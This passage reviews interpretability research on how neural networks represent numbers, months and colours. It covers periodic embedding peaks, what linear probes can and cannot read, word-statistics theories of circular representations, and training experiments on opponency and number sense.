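The study may also help to explain the hue loop that Savietto and colleagues found in vision-language models, where the similarity between two hues falls until they are about 90 degrees apart and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues found the same rise and fall for positions in a line, which they call ringing. They show that it occurs when a model has to pack many distinct points along a curve into a few dimensions. Suppose a network stores a hue θ on one circle that turns once and another that turns twice:

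(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ)

The similarity between two hues an angle Δ apart is then (cos Δ + cos 2Δ)/2. It falls from 1 to about −0.56 at 104 degrees, then rises back to 0 for opposite hues. The bend in the hue loop could therefore come from limited space rather than anything special about colour.

### Whether the traced circles are sufficient

An activation can be necessary for a calculation without being enough to correct it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) returned to the questions about months, with sums of up to 96. Llama 3.1 8B was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36.3% of the time overall. The researchers then fine-tuned it on sums of up to 24. Training on the correct months raised overall accuracy to 71.9%. Training only the shape of the circles that represent the starting month and the number of months to add, without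 using the model's answers, raised it to 73.3%.

Both kinds of training made the circles cleaner, but the cleaner circles alone did little to improve the model's answers. When Todd and colleagues copied them into the original model, its accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying activations in a random subspace of the same size had just as little effect. They recovered most of the improvement from training only by copying activations along the 16 directions in which the original and fine-tuned activations differed most.

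This result is consistent with the evidence that the model uses the circles. Feucht and colleagues had found that the model often calculates the right sum but fails to convert it to a month, and cleaner inputs to the addition would not correct that failure. But the result shows that the circles do not fully explain how the model answers, even for the task where researchers have traced them in the most detail.

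Feucht and colleagues did not trace how Llama converts 14 to February. They also studied only one model and only questions that add time, not ones that subtract it, such as "What month is four months before July?" The model could not do explicit modular arithmetic with periods of 7, 12 or 24, although it could answer many of the equivalent questions about days, months and hours.

The studies of ordinary addition used only numbers that fit in one token, so their results may not apply to models that split every number into digits, such as Gemma 2 9B. The account of line breaks does not explain how the model determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length, or how it handles words that span several tokens.

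Within these limits, the traced computations provide stronger evidence that a model uses a representation than a successful probe or a single edit does. The researchers predicted particular changes, such as "February" from the activation for 14 or a missed line break after "@@", and the models' outputs usually changed as predicted. But a model may not use the same mechanism whenever it works with numbers. Hanna and colleagues found that GPT-2 failed to complete "1732 is smaller than 17" correctly, although its circuit for comparing years could have produced a valid answer. The model used a different set of heads and MLPs for prompts like this one.

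## Training experiments that show where the representations come from

The traced computations come from a handful of trained models. Finding the same mechanisms in more trained models would be hard to interpret, because most are transformers and nearly all learned from web pages full of the same dates, prices and round numbers. Differences would be hard to interpret too, since any two models tend to differ in size, training text and tokeniser at once.

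In a training experiment, researchers train several networks that differ in only one respect and compare the representations that appear. If a representation weakens when researchers change the words around each number in the training text, it depends on those words, and there is some reason to expect it in other models that learn from similar text. The drawback is that researchers have to train many networks, so they use much smaller ones than the models people talk to.

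### Periodic peaks in number embeddings

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, used this design to find out why so many language models have periodic codes for numbers. They took the input embeddings e(n) of the numbers from 0 to 999 and measured how strongly the vectors repeat with each period T:

power(T) = ( |Σ e(n) cos(2πn/T)|² + |Σ e(n) sin(2πn/T)|² ) / 1000

Every pretrained model the researchers examined had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The models included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures, such as Mamba, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a single fixed vector. The peaks also appeared when the researchers replaced each number's embedding with a count of how often the number appears in the training text, presumably because round numbers such as 20 and 50 are more common than their neighbours.

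A periodic code should also let a linear probe read the remainder when a number is divided by 2, 5 or 10. (For 10, the remainder is the last digit.) Fu and colleagues scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

The score is a percentage, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A score of 85 for the last digit means the probe was right about 87% of the time.

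For a controlled comparison, they trained three networks of around 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. All used Llama 3's tokeniser, which has a single token for each of the 1,000 numbers. One was a transformer. Another was a Gated DeltaNet, a recent kind of recurrent network, which reads text in order and keeps a running memory of it. The third was an LSTM, a recurrent design from the 1990s.

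| Source of the number vectors | Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 | Score for odd or even | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | Yes | Chance | Chance |
| Number frequencies alone | Yes | Chance | Chance |

The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but the probe could not recover the last digit from its embeddings at all.

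### Why a peak does not make the remainder readable

Fu and colleagues prove that this can happen, and a small case shows how. Suppose a network gave each number a vector with only one entry:

e(n) = r + Bm

Here r is the remainder when n is divided by 2, and m is the number of whole pairs in n. For the number 5, r is 1 and m is 2. The constant B sets how far apart the pairs are:

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
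|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| B = 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |

When B is 0.1, a threshold at 0.6 separates the odd numbers from the even numbers. When B is 10, odd and even numbers alternate along the line, and the best single threshold classifies only four of the six correctly. But in both rows, the average position of the odd numbers is exactly 1 higher than that of the even numbers (1.1 against 0.1, and 11 against 10). The power at period 2 depends only on this difference, so it is 1.5 in both rows if we divide by 6 instead of 1,000.

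The probe does even worse with more numbers. For N numbers and a large B, the proof limits its accuracy to 1/T + (T − 1)/N, which is 10.9% for the last digits of 1,000 numbers.

Real embeddings have many coordinates (1,024 in these networks), so a probe can search for a direction in which the classes are far apart compared with the spread inside each class. In the small case, the variance between the two classes is 0.25 in both rows, while the variance inside each class is 0.0067 in the first row and 67 in the second. Fu and colleagues found that the best ratio of between-class to within-class variance for the last digit was about a hundred times higher in the transformer than in the LSTM. The last digit shifts the LSTM's vectors, but mainly along directions in which numbers with the same last digit also differ widely.

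The theorem's other half, that no linear probe can beat chance at a period with no power, is slightly too strong. If the numbers 0 to 5 had the values −1, 1, −1, 1, 2 and −2, the odd and even averages would both be 0 and the power at period 2 would be zero, yet a threshold at 0 would correctly classify four of the six as odd or even. Without power at a period, it is still true that no linear probe can separate the classes perfectly, and that logistic regression, the kind of linear probe Fu and colleagues trained, cannot beat chance.

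The result weakens one kind of evidence for a shared number code. Štefánik and colleagues found that eight language models had the same 63 strongest frequencies, but models can have the same strong frequencies even when remainders are easier to read from some models than from others.

### Changing the training text

To find out what makes the remainders readable, Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on altered versions of the text. In some versions, they blocked attention so that only a few numbers could influence one another, and in others they cut the text into short windows. They also replaced the numbers in each document with a run of numbers from other documents, or replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how often each number occurs overall.

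| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers within reach of one another | 77.2 |
| At most 2 numbers | 53.0 |
| Only 1 number | 45.0 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.3 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.3 |
| Numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Numbers drawn at random | Chance |

The peaks at 2, 5 and 10 survived every change, including the last, so number frequencies are enough to produce them. Readable remainders require information about which words and numbers occur together. The words around a number seem to matter most, since the score fell to 28.8 when the numbers came from other documents. But it stayed above chance, so the order of the numbers also helps.

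It is harder to tell how much the other numbers in a passage contribute. Restricting each stretch of text to one number also makes the stretch shorter, and the experiment with windows shows that shorter contexts alone lower the score. Cutting the text into equally short stretches regardless of where the numbers fall would separate the two effects.

Scores also varied between periods. With the unchanged text, the transformer scored 96.1 for the remainder after division by 2, 63.5 for 5 and 34.9 for 4, and was near chance for 3, 7 and 9. The score for 5 is surprisingly low, because a number's last digit determines its remainder after division by 5. The probe for the last digit was right 87% of the time, but the probe for that remainder was right only 71% of the time. To find the remainder, a linear probe has to group numbers ending in 1, for example, with those ending in 6, which are at opposite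 points on a circle with period 10. A low score can therefore mean that the information is present but arranged in a way that makes it hard for that linear probe to read.

### Architecture and optimiser

The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. Fu and colleagues compared AdamW, a standard choice, with a newer one called Muon. These are the scores for the last digit, with a third modern recurrent design, Mamba-2, added:

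| Network | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | Not reported | Chance |

Changing the optimiser shifted the scores by up to 13 points but had little effect on the peaks. Neither optimiser was better for every architecture. Word2vec and PPMI, a table of word associations, are simpler methods that learn only from which words occur near each other. They scored 29.3 and 27.1 on the same text.

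The LSTM's failure can't be a general weakness of recurrent networks, because two other recurrent designs did well. Fu and colleagues also argue that a lack of capacity isn't the cause, since an LSTM with 4 layers instead of 12 gave the same result. But testing a smaller LSTM can't show that the 12-layer one was large enough. A larger LSTM would be a better test, since the LSTM had 101 million parameters outside its embeddings, while the other networks had 185 to 189 million.

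These scores describe only the input embeddings. An LSTM could still compute the last digit in a later layer, and a transformer might not use the digit that a probe can read from its embeddings.

### Tokenisation and addition

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers of the same size on only addition. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits, so the tokeniser split them into groups of three. To add 347,800 and 15,450, the model has to output 363 and then 250. The 250 is the remainder when 800 + 450 is divided by 1,000, and the extra thousand is carried into the 363. The model therefore has to compute each group of the answer as a remainder after division by 1,000. Since 1,000 is divisible by 2, 5 and 10, and the model uses the same vectors for its input and output tokens, training pushes those vectors towards a periodic code. With both optimisers, probes recovered the remainders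 after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

In the other version, both numbers and their sum were below 1,000, so each fitted in one token and no sum wrapped around. The peaks then varied with the optimiser and the random seed, which sets the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. The probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, the model trained from one seed learned to add pairs it had not seen after about 1.6 to 2 billion tokens, while the model trained from another seed never did. *Context Staircase* (2026) describes a similar sensitivity in small models trained on addition tasks, where changing only the seed could align the embeddings with waves of different frequencies.

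Fu and colleagues conclude that the tokeniser determines whether a periodic code appears. This is plausible, but the two versions also differ in their training data. Only about 500,000 pairs of numbers have sums below 1,000, and the model went through them roughly 1,000 times, whereas nine-digit addition offers a practically unlimited supply of new sums. Training on the same small sums with a separate token for each digit would isolate the effect of the tokeniser.

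### Circles and lines from word statistics

Months, years and hues also form circles and curves in language models, and a recent theory derives such shapes from the training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often two words i and j occur near each other (Pᵢⱼ), compared with what their separate frequencies (Pᵢ and Pⱼ) would lead one to expect:

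M = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

M is 0 for a pair of words that occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 for a pair that occur together three times as often as chance predicts. Earlier work had shown that methods such as word2vec learn the strongest patterns in the table of these values.

For months, M depends almost entirely on how far apart the months are. January and March have about the same value as June and August, so moving every month forward by one leaves the table nearly unchanged. Karkada and colleagues prove that the strongest patterns in such a table are waves. If θ is a month's angle on the calendar, its vector is proportional to

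(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, ...)

In the texts they measured, M fell roughly exponentially as the gap grew. In that case the amplitudes are

aₖ = √( 2σ / (1 + σ²π²k²) )

where σ sets how slowly M falls. The first wave is always the strongest, which is why the months look like a circle when plotted in two dimensions. The faster waves bend the circle into further dimensions. A sequence with two ends, such as historical years, produces an open curve with ripples instead of a closed loop.

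The predicted shapes closely matched those in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in activations from Gemma 2 2B. But the curve for years had kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers in unusual detail, and "May" was out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb.

In a more demanding test, Karkada and colleagues set M to 0 for every pair of months, so that the table no longer contained any direct information about their order. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the seasons. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was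 not.

The theory also explains how a linear probe can read a value from a curve. If the positions x run from −1 to 1, the waves can add up to nearly a straight line:

x ≈ (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − ...)

One wave accounts for 61% of the variance in x, and ten account for 94%. A probe that reads years or numbers well is therefore weak evidence that a model stores them along a line. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry and includes the result for cycles as a special case.

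### What the theory predicts for colours and numbers

Karkada and colleagues mention the colour wheel as a closed sequence and the number line as an open one, but their experiments cover only months, years and US states. Their central assumption is less likely to hold for colour words than for months. Colour words are not evenly spaced around the wheel, and "red" and "green" may occur together more often than their distance on it suggests, because of traffic lights and Christmas decorations. For unevenly spaced words, the theory predicts only that the main directions change slowly from one word to its neighbours, but that would still produce a rough loop.

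Researchers could repeat the months experiment with colour words. If they removed every association between those words, others such as "grass", "blood" and "sky" might still preserve the order of the hues, as seasonal words did for the months. That result would help explain how a model trained only on text could learn that orange lies between red and yellow.

The prediction for numbers depends on what determines how often two numbers occur together. If it is their difference, the theory predicts an open, rippled curve with even spacing. If it is their ratio, so that 10 and 20 are as closely associated as 100 and 200, the same derivation applies to their logarithms, and the spacing would be logarithmic. An association that simply weakens with distance would not produce peaks at 2, 5 and 10, but these could appear if numbers that differ by a multiple of 10 occurred together unusually often,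 as in "10, 20, 30".

The peaks that Fu and colleagues produced from frequencies alone need another explanation, because M already corrects for frequency. They may arise because a language model has to predict how common each number is, and their models use the same vectors for input and output.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, assume that the representations lie on a curve and ask what distances along it mean. They also assume that the cosine similarity of the representations falls as nearby values, such as two similar hues, move apart. If the similarity is about 1 − cd² for values a small distance d apart, the distance between their representations is about √(2c) × d. Adding up these short distances shows that the length of any path along the curve is proportional to the distance between the values.

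Modell and colleagues tested this on colour names in an OpenAI text-embedding model. The names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, although the researchers consider it only "weakly plausible" that distances along the loop match those on the wheel. They removed greyish and very bright colours and the names of fruits and gemstones, and looked only at a few main directions. The loop is still useful evidence about the weak match that Loyola and colleagues found between colour names and CIELAB, because it shows that a text model can order hues within a small part of its vectors.

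Even spacing did not fit GPT-2's representations of the years of the twentieth century. The researchers then tried the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 came out, and it fit nearly perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). On that scale, the gap between 1989 and 1999 is more than four times the gap between 1900 and 1910. They chose this formula after the first one failed, so it needs testing on models with other release dates. If the formula holds, the symmetry that Karkada and colleagues assume, in which every ten-year gap counts the same, is only approximate for years.

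### Narrow bottlenecks and colour opponency

Researchers can vary the architecture of a vision network and see how its colour code changes. Some cells in the primate visual system are colour-opponent, meaning some colours raise their activity above a baseline and others lower it. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2020) tested whether a narrow layer near the input makes artificial units colour-opponent too.

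The researchers trained networks to sort small photographs from a collection called CIFAR-10 into ten categories. The second layer, the bottleneck, had between 1 and 32 filters, and up to four more convolutional layers followed it. They trained ten networks for each combination of width and depth. They then showed each network plain images in every hue and called a unit opponent if it responded more to some hues than to a black image, and less to others.

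In networks with a single-filter bottleneck, nearly all the bottleneck units were colour-opponent, and opponency was less common in the next layer. The two layers were more alike when the bottleneck was wider. Units in narrow bottlenecks mostly responded to extreme values of the screen's red, green and blue channels, such as pure green against magenta. In wide bottlenecks, particularly in shallow networks, some units preferred specific hues such as orange-red. Harris and colleagues suggest that a narrow bottleneck forces the network to use a simple, efficient code, which later layers can turn into responses to particular hues.

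They then changed the training in several ways:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No training, random weights | No opponent units |
| Random weights with the mean and variance of trained ones | Some opponent units, but not the trained pattern across layers |
| All hues rotated by 90 degrees | The preference for orange-red moved to green |
| Colour channels shuffled at random | Most colour opponency disappeared, but units still responded to light-dark patterns in opposite ways |
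| Images in CIELAB coordinates | Nearly the same pattern across layers |
| Photographs of house numbers | Much less colour opponency |
| ImageNet photographs | The pattern appeared only partly, with the narrowest bottlenecks |

The first control may be weaker than it looks. If the untrained networks had no constant terms, as is common before training, a black image would give every unit an activation of 0. These units cannot output less than 0, so none could have counted as opponent, whatever its weights. The second control is more informative because it produced some opponent units without the organisation that training creates.

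The shuffled channels provide the best evidence that opponency depends on useful colour information, because the images contained the same values but colour no longer helped to identify the objects. The ImageNet result limits how far the findings generalise, but those networks were only 5% to 20% accurate, so they provide little evidence of what a narrow bottleneck would do in a network that had learned the task well.

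### A number line from putting and taking

Kondapaneni and Perona (2021), in *A Number Sense as an Emergent Property of the Manipulating Brain*, instead changed the training task to test whether a network could learn to order images by number without being told how many objects each contained. They based the task on a child playing with a bowl of small toys, who can put one in, take one out or shake the bowl. The network learned to identify the action from images taken before and after it. One part of the network converted each image into a point, usually with two coordinates, and another part compared the two points. The training images contained at most three objects.

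The researchers then gave the network images of up to 30 objects. The points for these images lay along a line, almost perfectly in order of number. Images with zero to about six objects formed a separate cluster for each number, while the clusters for larger numbers merged. The researchers estimated the count from an image's position on the line, using the distance between the clusters for zero and one as the unit. These estimates were fairly accurate, with a slight tendency to be too low for large numbers, as people's estimates are.

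The action labels amount to the change in the count (one more for putting, one fewer for taking and no change for shaking), although Kondapaneni and Perona describe naming the action as unrelated to number. Objects could move during all three actions, so their positions were not a reliable clue. A network could solve the task with four unordered clusters and a separate rule for each pair, but arranging the counts along a line is simpler, because one subtraction works for every pair. The order of the first few numbers is therefore less surprising than its continuation up to 30.

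The line doesn't seem to reflect total brightness, since it also appeared when the squares varied in size and contrast. The researchers checked other image properties and found no convincing alternative to number. Units tuned to number also occur in untrained networks, so measuring the same points before training would show how much of the line comes from learning the actions.

### When similar representations do the same work

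The network trained on putting and taking objects could not make full use of its number line. It identified the action with less than 1% error for up to three objects, but its errors increased steadily beyond that, even though the line still placed the images in order. The part of the network that compares points on the line had never learned to recognise a step between larger numbers.

Networks can also perform the same task with representations that look different. One transformer learned to add small numbers, but a probe could not read remainders from its representations, while the transformers trained on nine-digit sums had a clear periodic code. OLMo 2 32B is accurate at arithmetic even though its input embeddings have little of the wave pattern.

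Two networks can have the same peaks in power at each period and still differ in what a linear probe can read, because the power is summed over all the coordinates, which discards their directions. Distances between items are more informative. If all the distances in two networks were identical, one set of points would be a rotated or mirrored copy of the other, and every linear probe that worked on one would have an equivalent for the other. Real matches are imperfect, even the close one between the hue loops of three vision-language models, and a small mismatch can matter if it affects, for example, the circle for a number's last digit.

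A direct test would be to train two networks that differ only in their random seed, find the rotation that best aligns their number vectors, and replace the second network's vectors with the rotated vectors from the first. If the second network could still add, its later layers would be able to use either set of vectors. If it failed even though the distances between vectors matched closely across the two networks, those layers must depend on something that the comparison of distances missed.
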